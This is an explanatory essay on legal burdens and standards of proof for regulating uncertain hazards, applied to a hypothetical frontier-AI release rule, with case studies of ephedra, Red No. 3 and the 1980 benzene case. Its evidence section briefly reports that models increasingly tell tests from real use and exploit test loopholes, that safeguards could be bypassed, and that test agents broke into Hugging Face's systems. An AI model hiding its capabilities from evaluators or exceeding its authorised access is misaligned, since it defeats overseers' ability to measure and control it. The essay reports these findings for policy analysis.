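# Legal standards of proof for regulating uncertain hazards, applied to frontier AI

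## What the law asks before a hazard may be regulated

Governments restrict products and activities that may injure people, such as pesticides, medicines, food dyes, aircraft and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most legal systems attach conditions to that power. To impose a restriction or defend one in court, the government may have to show that a danger exists, that the danger is large enough to matter, or that the restriction is worth its cost. These conditions matter most when the size of the hazard is unknown, and they vary between statutes and sometimes between clauses of the same statute.

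People debating AI tend to combine all of this into a single demand for "evidence". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) collects several such demands, including one from seventeen authors who argue that the risks behind a highly committal policy "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The paper replies that it is counterproductive to postpone transparency and accountability rules for lack of evidence. Both positions leave five legal questions open: who has to produce the evidence, how convincing it must be, how large a risk it must show, how closely a court will review the decision, and whether it matters if a legislature or an agency made it.

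### Five questions about proof

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. The U.S. Congress's *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*, which covers vitamins, herbs and other supplements, requires the government to prove every element of its case that a supplement is unlawful. For an ingredient already on the market in October 1994, that means proving a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury". For a newer ingredient, the government need only prove that there is too little information to give reasonable assurance of safety, and the maker must generally send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its safety evidence 75 days before the first sale. A lack of safety evidence can therefore be enough to make a supplement unlawful if its ingredient is new, but not if the ingredient is old.

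The burden of proof also affects who does the research. In the 1990s the FDA began to receive reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths among people who took ephedra, a herbal stimulant marketed for weight loss. Supplement makers did not have to give the agency scientific data, so little research had been published. The FDA proposed warnings and dose limits in 1997 but withdrew them in 2000 after Congress's audit office criticised its analysis. It then paid for further research. Ephedra stayed on sale until the FDA banned it in 2004, by which time the agency's file ran to more than 130,000 pages and included about 19,000 reports of adverse events.

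How strong the proof must be is a separate question, called the standard of proof. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The supplements act names no standard, so in *Nutraceutical Corporation v. von Eschenbach* (2006) the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the usual one for administrative cases, the preponderance of the evidence. Under that standard, a fact must be shown to be more likely than not. A supplement maker had sued to keep selling ephedra at 10 milligrams a day or less. The trial judge held that the FDA had not met the standard for so low a dose, but the appeals court held that it had.

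The standard of proof applies to a claim about risk, which people easily mistake for a claim that harm will occur. Suppose an inspector must show by a preponderance of the evidence that a bridge has a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing this year. She has to show that the 1 in 100 figure is probably right, not that the bridge will probably collapse. The size of the risk that justifies action is called the magnitude threshold, and a law can set it very low while still requiring firm proof that the risk meets it.

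Food dyes are an extreme case because the legal threshold for banning them is close to zero. The Delaney Clause, which Congress applied to colour additives in 1960, forbids the FDA from authorising a colour that causes cancer in humans or animals at any dose. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye common in sweets and frostings, because two studies had found cancer in male rats at high doses. The firm evidence in rats was enough to require this, even though the agency said that the dye acts on rats through a hormonal mechanism that humans lack and that the available science does not support claims of a risk to people.

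Other thresholds are relative or numerical. The Tenth Circuit read "significant" risk to mean a great danger and "unreasonable" risk to mean one that outweighs the product's benefits. A modest risk was therefore enough to justify action against ephedra, whose best proven benefit was modest, short-term weight loss. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects figures from industries with long safety records. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

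The standard of review determines how closely a court checks what a legislature or agency decided. Under the supplements act, courts must decide issues "de novo", or without deference. The Tenth Circuit confined that instruction to cases in which the government prosecutes a seller. When a company attacks a general rule, the court said, judges should uphold it if the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational basis. The FDA's consultant had estimated the danger of swallowed ephedra partly from a study of people who received infusions of adrenaline, a related drug. The trial judge rejected his calculations, but the appeals judges, applying the more deferential standard, left the weighing of such studies to the FDA. Their opinion does not clearly separate two tests, since it holds both that the FDA proved its case by a preponderance of the evidence and that the FDA was not arbitrary.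 An agency can pass the second test on evidence that would not convince a judge who weighed it afresh. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the deference that courts had long given agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes, but courts still review an agency's scientific judgments with some restraint.

Finally, what the law requires depends on who is regulating. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and it must usually defend its rule on a written record. A legislature can act on much less evidence. When an American statute regulates ordinary business, courts generally ask only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for it, though they review the statute more closely if it affects a protected right such as free speech. California, for example, had banned Red No. 3 before the FDA acted, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization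 of Color Additive* (2025) notes. Given the FDA's own account of the science, the agency could hardly have banned the dye under a statute that required a finding of significant risk to people. It could act because Congress had set the policy for all such dyes 65 years earlier.

### Risk, uncertainty and the two errors

All five questions are easier to answer when someone can quantify the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) explains that decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available. Strictly, probabilities are known only in cases like dice and coin tosses, so the distinction is one of degree. A machine part with decades of failure records is close to a case of risk, while a new type of part, for which engineers can offer only an estimate, is further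 towards uncertainty. For the purposes of regulation, scientific uncertainty means that nobody can reliably estimate the probability or the size of a harm from the available evidence.

A regulator in that position can make two kinds of error. It can restrict something harmless, which statisticians call a false positive or type I error, or leave something harmful alone, a false negative or type II error. Scientists mostly guard against false positives, because a claim accepted too early misleads everyone who builds on it. An airline with a suspect engine has the opposite priority, because flying with a faulty engine may kill everybody on board, while delaying a flight for a sound one is only a nuisance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a chemical whose first toxicity tests are inconclusive. The results raise a reasonable suspicion but fall short of scientific proof, so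 a regulator who acts only on established science would disregard them. According to the entry, it would be a strange coincidence if science and policy always needed the same amount of evidence.

The amount of evidence a policy needs depends on how large a loss each error would cause. Suppose a regulator believes with probability *p* that a food additive is harmful. Restricting it would cause a loss of *C* if it is harmless, and leaving it alone would cause a loss of *H* if it is harmful. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C* from restricting and *p* × *H* from doing nothing, so restricting is the better choice once *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*).

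| Cost of restricting a harmless additive | Cost of leaving a harmful additive alone | Restrict if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $10 million | 90% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $10 million | $90 million | 10% |
| $10 million | $990 million | 1% |

If a law applies the preponderance standard only to whether the additive is harmful, the standard matches the second row, where both mistakes are equally bad. As the possible harm grows, the sensible threshold for regulating falls. Some regulators go further and penalise large accidents more than in proportion to their size. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident that kills 100 people must be a hundred times less likely than one that kills ten.

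The same arithmetic applies to the debate about AI evidence. If a model turns out to be harmless, a duty to publish its test results will have wasted little, but a ban may have wasted a great deal. So it could be right both to require strong evidence for "highly committal" policy and to adopt transparency rules now.

The formula cannot supply *p*. If the evidence supports any figure between 1% and 30%, and the threshold is 10%, the calculation gives no answer. The side that had to prove the figure then loses because it has not met its burden of proof.

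### Frontier AI and the example rule

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places them at the top of a wider class, foundation models, which take very large amounts of data and computing power to build and serve many applications. The models that qualify as frontier change quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

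Legislators need a test that is easier to apply than "most capable". Many rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. A 2023 US presidential order, since rescinded, imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25. Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. They would have most safeguards depend on a model's tested capabilities. They think limits on risk itself, like those in aviation, would be better in principle, but they judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

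AI has no exposure-response curve. A toxicologist can feed animals rising doses of a chemical, find the highest dose with no visible effect and, by a traditional rule of thumb, allow people a hundredth of that dose. Nothing comparable links a model's size or test scores to a number of injuries. The harm depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues point out that much of this knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might attack.

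Regulators also have few past AI disasters to count. The FDA had thousands of reports about ephedra, whereas estimates of catastrophic harm from AI rest mostly on modeling and expert judgment. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence does not require observed harm, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. The comparison is limited because that prediction rests on mature physics, while they call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature in the same report. Evidence from capability tests is growing, but experts interpret it very differently.

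The speed of AI development makes both problems worse. The FDA took about seven years to get from its first ephedra proposal to its ban. A seven-year AI rulemaking that ended in 2026 would have begun in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and much of its early record would describe obsolete systems. Bommasani and colleagues quote an international scientific report that calls the result an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary and waiting may leave society unprepared. These are the same two errors, and regulators have poor information about how likely either is.

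We can compare what different laws would require by applying them to one invented regulation. Under this *example rule*, before releasing a model it trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must have an outside evaluator test whether the model can help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons. If the model scores above a set level, the developer must withhold it until safeguards are shown to work.

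By the arithmetic above, the duty to withhold a model needs a stronger case than the duty to test it, because a mistake does more harm. Testing a harmless model wastes a fee and perhaps some weeks, while withholding one deprives its users of everything they would have done with it. Under the rule, the developer carries the burden of proof on safeguards, and doubt about them keeps the model off the market. If the developer challenges the rule itself in court, the government may have to prove that it had sufficient grounds to impose the rule.

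### Three legal systems

How much proof the law requires before a hazard may be regulated depends on where the regulation is challenged. In the United States, federal agencies make rules under statutes that each set their own threshold. These thresholds range from the Delaney Clause to the finding of "significant risk" that the Supreme Court has required of the workplace-safety agency since 1980. State legislatures can also pass laws. The European Union legislates for 27 countries, and its courts recognise a precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before science has fully demonstrated a risk, usually on the basis of a scientific risk assessment. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade agreements and does not regulate products. When one government complains that another's restriction blocks its exports, a WTO panel decides whether the agreements allow the restriction.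 The panel cannot strike down a domestic law, but a government that loses and keeps its restriction may face retaliatory tariffs. An AI developer could not bring such a case itself and would have to persuade its government to do so.

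## The evidence about frontier AI that a regulator could use

A government that had to defend the example rule at the end of 2026 could put on the record tests of what models can do, a randomised trial in a biology laboratory, a few incidents and the developers' own findings. Most of this evidence is about capability. Less of it is about harm that has already occurred, and almost none gives the probability of future harm. The same distinction applies to a lock-picking tool. A demonstration proves that the tool opens most locks, and a burglary committed with it proves that someone has used it to do harm. The chance that burglars will rob a given house this year also depends on how many of them own the tool and how many houses have alarms.

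### Tests of hacking ability

The most developed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release. AISI builds cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks, and sets models to break into them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. The hardest, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

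The results below come from The Decoder and two 2026 Help Net Security articles: *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which covers tests up to May, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which covers the Zero Energy results of 1 December.

| Range | Model and developer | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
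| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version (Anthropic) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Every completed run |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. At the 95% confidence level, six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and the gap between the two versions of Mythos could easily be due to chance.

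AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. The models' only goal was to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, and AISI did not tell them how. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

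A court would hear many objections to this test, most of them from AISI's own report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection software but no security team to respond. A misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, and the range left out the cloud services that most real organisations rely on. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI thinks that bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' performance, and it described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta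 Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The missing safeguards matter most for the example rule, which allows the release of a capable model once its safeguards work. Zero Energy shows what the models could do if someone got round their safeguards, but not how hard that would be. Separate evidence on this comes from AISI, which at the end of 2025 could still find some way past the protections of every system it had tested, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Finding a general method took hours, up from minutes earlier.

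Zero Energy is good evidence of capability from a body independent of OpenAI. It is harder to check as science, because AISI published the results itself, in a blog post and a technical report, and few outsiders could repeat an experiment that requires both the range and models without safeguards. AISI also tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, which is closer to the question in the example rule.

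Results like these go out of date within months. AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat the new trend by a wide margin. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that the longest task in the set takes an expert only 12 hours, and so the test can no longer show where the best models begin to fail. An agency that closed its record in May 2026 could have cited a break-in to a weakly defended network, but its record would have lacked the break-in to a hardened network that had followed by December.

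### Help for novices in the laboratory

The other half of the example rule's test concerns biological weapons, where an important question is whether a model helps people who lack the necessary skills. Models do well on written biology exams, but laboratory work also takes manual skill, which written exams don't measure. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public randomised trial on this question. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks with or without language models. Together, the tasks imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group, and independent judges assessed the work. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on the main measure.

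A trial of this size can miss a large effect, so the result does not show that the models were no help. If 10% of novices succeeded on their own and 20% succeeded with a model, a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss that doubling more than half of the time. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about those on sale at the end of 2026.

The UK government's account is more alarming. When it announced AISI's findings in December 2025, it said that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Both findings could be true if the tasks or measures differed. But the announcement gives no figure, so the trial is better evidence, even though it is a preprint, released before peer review. Another preprint, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), covers biology tasks done on a computer, with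 ten participants from outside the sciences and 47 from scientific or technical fields. Such tasks are easier to run but leave out the manual skills that Hong and colleagues tested.

Even a clear effect in the laboratory would not give the probability of an attack. A model that raised an untrained group's chance of success from 1% to 3% would add an average of 20 attacks a year if 1,000 groups tried annually, but only one every five years if ten did. A trial can help to estimate this increase in the chance of success, which researchers call the marginal risk, but not how many groups would try.

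### Incidents and developers' own findings

Incidents are the only direct evidence of harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, both published investigations in August, so the public record does not depend only on the developer's account. The intrusion proves that AI agents can attack a real company, which tests on simulated networks cannot prove. But it fits the example rule poorly, because the rule only stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and these agents did their damage during the developer's own testing. A regulator can also infer little from one intrusion about how often such intrusions will happen, or about the chance of mass casualties. Legislators have since responded with bills, which a later section covers.

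In December The Jakarta Post reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model planned the whole attack or only corrected the spelling in a fraudulent email. Hackers attacked governments long before these models existed, so a regulator would have to show what the AI had added. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds growing evidence of AI use in real attacks, but attributes that evidence to security analyses by AI companies.

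Those companies also report on their own models in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some of these reports contain uncomfortable findings. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues collects several from 2025:

- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
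- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyber-attacks.

A company's statement that it cannot rule out a danger would prove little by itself under the preponderance standard, because the company has not found that the danger exists. The statement could carry more weight under a law that lets the government act before a risk is fully demonstrated. The companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Anthropic's, at the time, concerned significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training, while Google's concerned cutting the cost of serious cyber-attacks by a factor of ten or more.

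The developer chooses these tests, sets the threshold and writes up the result. It also has a legal reason to be discreet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and others, notes that lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent may later use the documents in court. An admission in a system card is therefore usually more persuasive than a reassurance.

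Regulators also have a technical reason to trust reassuring test results less than alarming ones. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model breaks into a network without exploiting a flaw in the test, it has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have that ability too.

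### What reaches federal agencies

A US agency can get some of this evidence from the public, because it usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it before issuing a final one. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments in 40 federal dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) on AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They started with 13,698 comments, removed the very short and duplicate ones, and used a language model to extract the citations from the rest.

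Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group, but comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. A little over half of the 779 commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of the self-citations.

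Of their 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints rather than peer-reviewed articles, and 43.5% of the individual preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Opponents could use federal rules on peer review and scientific quality, discussed later with the asbestos ban, to attack an agency record built on preprints. But AI researchers routinely publish first as preprints, so an agency that ignored them would be relying on older work about older models.

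Tran and colleagues think the thin citations in business submissions conflict with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and they raise the possibility that those calls are a delaying tactic. Their data cannot establish a motive. They also left out attached reports, so a company that attached its own test data would seem to have offered little evidence. They could not tell whether any citation changed an agency's mind, and their paper is also a preprint.

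### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Calls for evidence-based AI policy multiplied in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, observed that many of the people making these calls doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the source of the demand quoted in the previous section for a high evidentiary standard behind "highly committal" policy. They warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators did not clearly understand the risks. But they also favoured transparency requirements and suggested a registry of capable models.

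Casper and his co-authors reply that too high a standard of proof can keep the evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of the relevant information, so a government that cannot require disclosure until it has proof of danger may never obtain that proof. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do. In food law, a requirement to label nutrition is a process rule and an ingredient ban is a substantive one. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule.

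They list 15 process rules that governments could adopt, including model registration, incident reporting and independent risk assessment. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessment in February 2025. They point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 statement had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The statement's writers later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. The ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

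These two groups mostly agree once disclosure is considered separately from restriction. Both want more transparency now, and both accept that weak evidence can justify waiting before a ban. In a 2025 *Science* article, presented in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, many of the 2024 group recommended that governments require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, the first authors on the two sides, both belong to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

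Some remaining differences affect the example rule. The 2024 statement objects that no solid evidence supports the computing thresholds in existing laws and asks for rigorous studies before governments set them. Casper and his co-authors answer that a badly placed threshold for a disclosure duty gives a few companies some unnecessary paperwork. This answer is weaker for the example rule, where the same threshold can also lead to a model being withheld. Casper and his co-authors would also let governments require independent risk assessments, whereas the *Science* paper recommends only that governments create incentives for testing before release. A compulsory test falls between disclosure and restriction, because a developer that must wait for the evaluator cannot release its model in the meantime.

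Neither side says how much evidence would justify withholding a model. The terms "high" and "not necessarily decisive" don't give a numerical threshold, so two people could accept everything in both papers and still disagree about whether the Zero Energy result is enough.

Other participants object to disclosure duties, or at least hold a position that would rule them out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Taken literally, this would postpone even a duty to publish test results, which are part of the evidence governments need to estimate those risks. Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to restrictions or lawsuits. Casper and his co-authors agree that it might, but only if the information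 persuades officials to act, which they regard as the purpose of evidence-based policy.

Disclosure eases the "evidence dilemma" from the previous section but does not remove it. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues add that measures adopted too early may become entrenched even if they do not work. An entrenched disclosure rule would be a relatively small burden, and it would produce information while the government waited for better evidence. But that information is less useful if models behave differently when tested, and a serious accident could still happen before there is enough evidence to justify the measures that would have prevented it.

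The 2024 statement also proposes that researchers and governments agree in advance on how to respond to particular findings. People who disagree about whether a model will ever be dangerous might still agree on what to do if it passes a certain test. Under the example rule, for instance, a score above the set level triggers the duty to withhold. The government would still have to justify the level, and scientists have no settled way to agree on one. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy like the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change runs for climate science, though he was writing before the United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI. Until such a process exists, a developer that challenges the example rule should have little trouble finding qualified experts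 to testify that the level is wrong.

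## The benzene case of 1980 and the significant-risk requirement

A regulator that bases a safety limit on disputed evidence may first have to prove that the danger is large enough to regulate. The best-known requirement of this kind in American law comes from a case about benzene, which is found in petrol and many industrial solvents and causes leukaemia in heavily exposed workers. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected a stricter federal limit on benzene in workplace air because the agency that set it had not first found that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit.

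That agency was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. Two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 governed its powers. Section 3(8) defines a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Section 6(b)(5), which covers toxic materials, requires the Secretary of Labor to set the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible" and on the best available evidence, that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of regular exposure. OSHA relied on section 6(b)(5) and never cited section 3(8) in its long explanation of the benzene rule.

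### From 10 parts per million to 1

Since 1971 OSHA had limited benzene to an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) over an eight-hour day, a figure it took from a voluntary national standard. In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. Unless someone proved that a carcinogen had a safe level, OSHA's general policy was to assume that it had none and to require the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach, so it did not need evidence of harm at 10 ppm. When it proposed the new limit, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

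The policy had some scientific support. According to the "one-hit" theory, a single molecule of a carcinogen can cause a mutation that eventually leads to a tumour. Industry witnesses replied that the body has several defences, such as DNA repair. Some scientists on both sides thought that each person probably has a safe threshold, but thresholds vary greatly and nobody could measure them. Industry therefore had no practical way to prove that any level was safe for everyone.

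The evidence was strong at high exposures and thin near the old limit.

| Benzene in the air | Evidence before OSHA |
|---|---|
| 20,000 ppm | Can kill within minutes |
| 250–500 ppm | Vertigo, nausea and other signs of mild poisoning |
| 150–650 ppm | About twice the expected rate of leukaemia among Turkish shoemakers |
| Above 25–40 ppm, over long periods | Blood disorders, including aplastic anaemia, which is usually fatal |
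| Below 25 ppm | Slight changes in the blood in several studies; chromosome damage in some studies but not others |
| 2–9 ppm | Three leukaemia deaths among 594 Dow Chemical workers, against 0.2 expected |

The Dow researchers did not regard their result as proof that benzene had caused the three leukaemia deaths. All three men had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and no workers with much higher benzene exposures had died of leukaemia. OSHA said only that it could not rule out benzene as the cause.

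Another study at first seemed to fill the gap. OSHA's research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), traced 748 workers from two Ohio factories and found seven deaths from leukaemia, about five times the normal number. Its interim report put most exposures between zero and 15 ppm. That estimate relied on a 1946 report that called the levels at one factory "safe", which at the time meant anything up to 100 ppm. A 1948 report on the other factory recorded well over 100 ppm, with peaks of 1,000 ppm in some areas. OSHA eventually accepted that it could not link the deaths to any particular exposure level.

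OSHA estimated that the 1 ppm limit would require about $266 million of investment, around $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. Only about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The cost per worker was about $1,390 in the rubber industry but $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene, where 300 people would benefit. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall called these averages misleading, because employers would pay most of the cost once and the equipment would keep protecting people hired later.

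An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among roughly 30,000 workers. He admitted that his data were "lousy" and the estimate "slightly better than a guess". OSHA rejected the estimate and said that no reliable one was possible, but that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

### What the plurality required

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, called a plurality opinion because no opinion had the support of a majority. Stevens began with the word "safe" in section 3(8). Driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk, he reasoned, but few people would call them unsafe, so a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a *significant* risk. Before issuing any permanent standard, OSHA therefore had to find that such a risk existed and that a change in practices could reduce it. The strict language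 of section 6(b)(5) applied only after OSHA had made that finding.

Stevens drew support from the history of the act. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick asked how anyone could comply in Florida, where mosquitoes bite employees, and Congress changed "any" to "material". Stevens also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own theory that no level was safe, under which it should have pushed exposures as close to zero as each industry could manage. Instead it applied a 1 ppm limit to every industry for administrative convenience, and it required no regular monitoring or medical examinations below 0.5 ppm.

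Stevens also worried about how much power OSHA's reading of the law would give it. NIOSH had listed 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens. If OSHA could justify the lowest feasible limit just by finding that a substance could cause cancer, it could impose enormous costs on most of American industry for little benefit. A law that gave an agency so much freedom might also violate the Constitution, which reserves legislative power to Congress, so Stevens preferred a reading that avoided the problem.

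OSHA had argued that, because the science was uncertain, industry should have to prove that a safe level existed. Stevens replied that an agency proposing a rule normally bears the burden of proof. Congress can reverse that burden, as it had for pesticides, whose makers must show that their products are safe, but it had not done so in this act. OSHA therefore had to meet the preponderance standard by showing that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk of material health impairment.

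Stevens did not set a number for "significant", and said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". For example, he considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it.

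The first figure is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from repeated exposure, so the millionfold difference between them is misleading. Someone who took five such drinks a day for 45 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 12,000, only about twelve times lower than one in a thousand. Stevens did not say whether he would consider that total significant, so his examples leave much of the range between them open.

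Stevens made several concessions to scientific uncertainty. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or reach anything like scientific certainty. If a body of reputable scientific thought supported its assumptions, it could choose cautious ones and err toward protecting workers too much rather than too little. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit to check whether the limit was strict enough. In a footnote, he agreed with Marshall that facts can establish the size of a risk, but that calling it "significant" is largely a policy judgment.

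OSHA lost because it had relied on its carcinogen policy instead of making the required finding of significant risk. The Court did not decide that benzene was safe at 10 ppm, and Stevens expressly declined to say what findings the evidence could support.

### The other opinions

*The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law-journal comment published the following year, called the Court's opinion "lengthy and confusing". The way the justices voted is part of the reason. Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart joined all of Stevens's opinion. Justice Lewis Powell joined most of it, but not the part that contains "more likely than not", the two numerical illustrations and the allowance for cautious assumptions, so these often-quoted passages had only three votes. Powell still required a finding of significant risk, however, and lower courts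 have since applied those passages as law.

Powell thought that OSHA had made a fallback argument from the evidence and that the Court should judge it. He found the question close but agreed that the agency had not carried its burden. He would have let OSHA rely on the weight of expert opinion when no known method could produce a reasonable numerical estimate. He also relied on a ground that the plurality left undecided. In his view, the costs of a standard must bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits, and OSHA had announced that they did without explaining how it had determined this.

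Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote against the rule because he thought the statute unconstitutionally gave away legislative power. In his view, Congress had avoided the central choice of whether to balance lives against money or to protect lives at almost any cost short of wrecking an industry. He thought the words "to the extent feasible" gave the Secretary no guidance on where to stop. He would have struck down the first sentence of section 6(b)(5) as it applied to substances with no known or achievable safe level. No other justice joined him, and the Court had not struck down a federal statute on that ground since 1935.

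Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought the plurality had invented the requirement, since "reasonably necessary or appropriate" was a stock phrase that courts had never used to override a more specific command. He also read the record differently. OSHA had held 17 days of hearings with 95 witnesses, considered the evidence at every exposure level, and concluded that benzene was dangerous above 1 ppm even though nobody could say how dangerous. He thought this was enough under a statute that told the agency to act on the best available evidence.

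Powell and the four dissenters agreed that OSHA could regulate a risk it could not quantify. The plurality did not clearly reject this view. Marshall suggested that OSHA might reissue the same limit if it reviewed the evidence and found, on cautious assumptions, that the risk was significant.

### Does the test reward ignorance?

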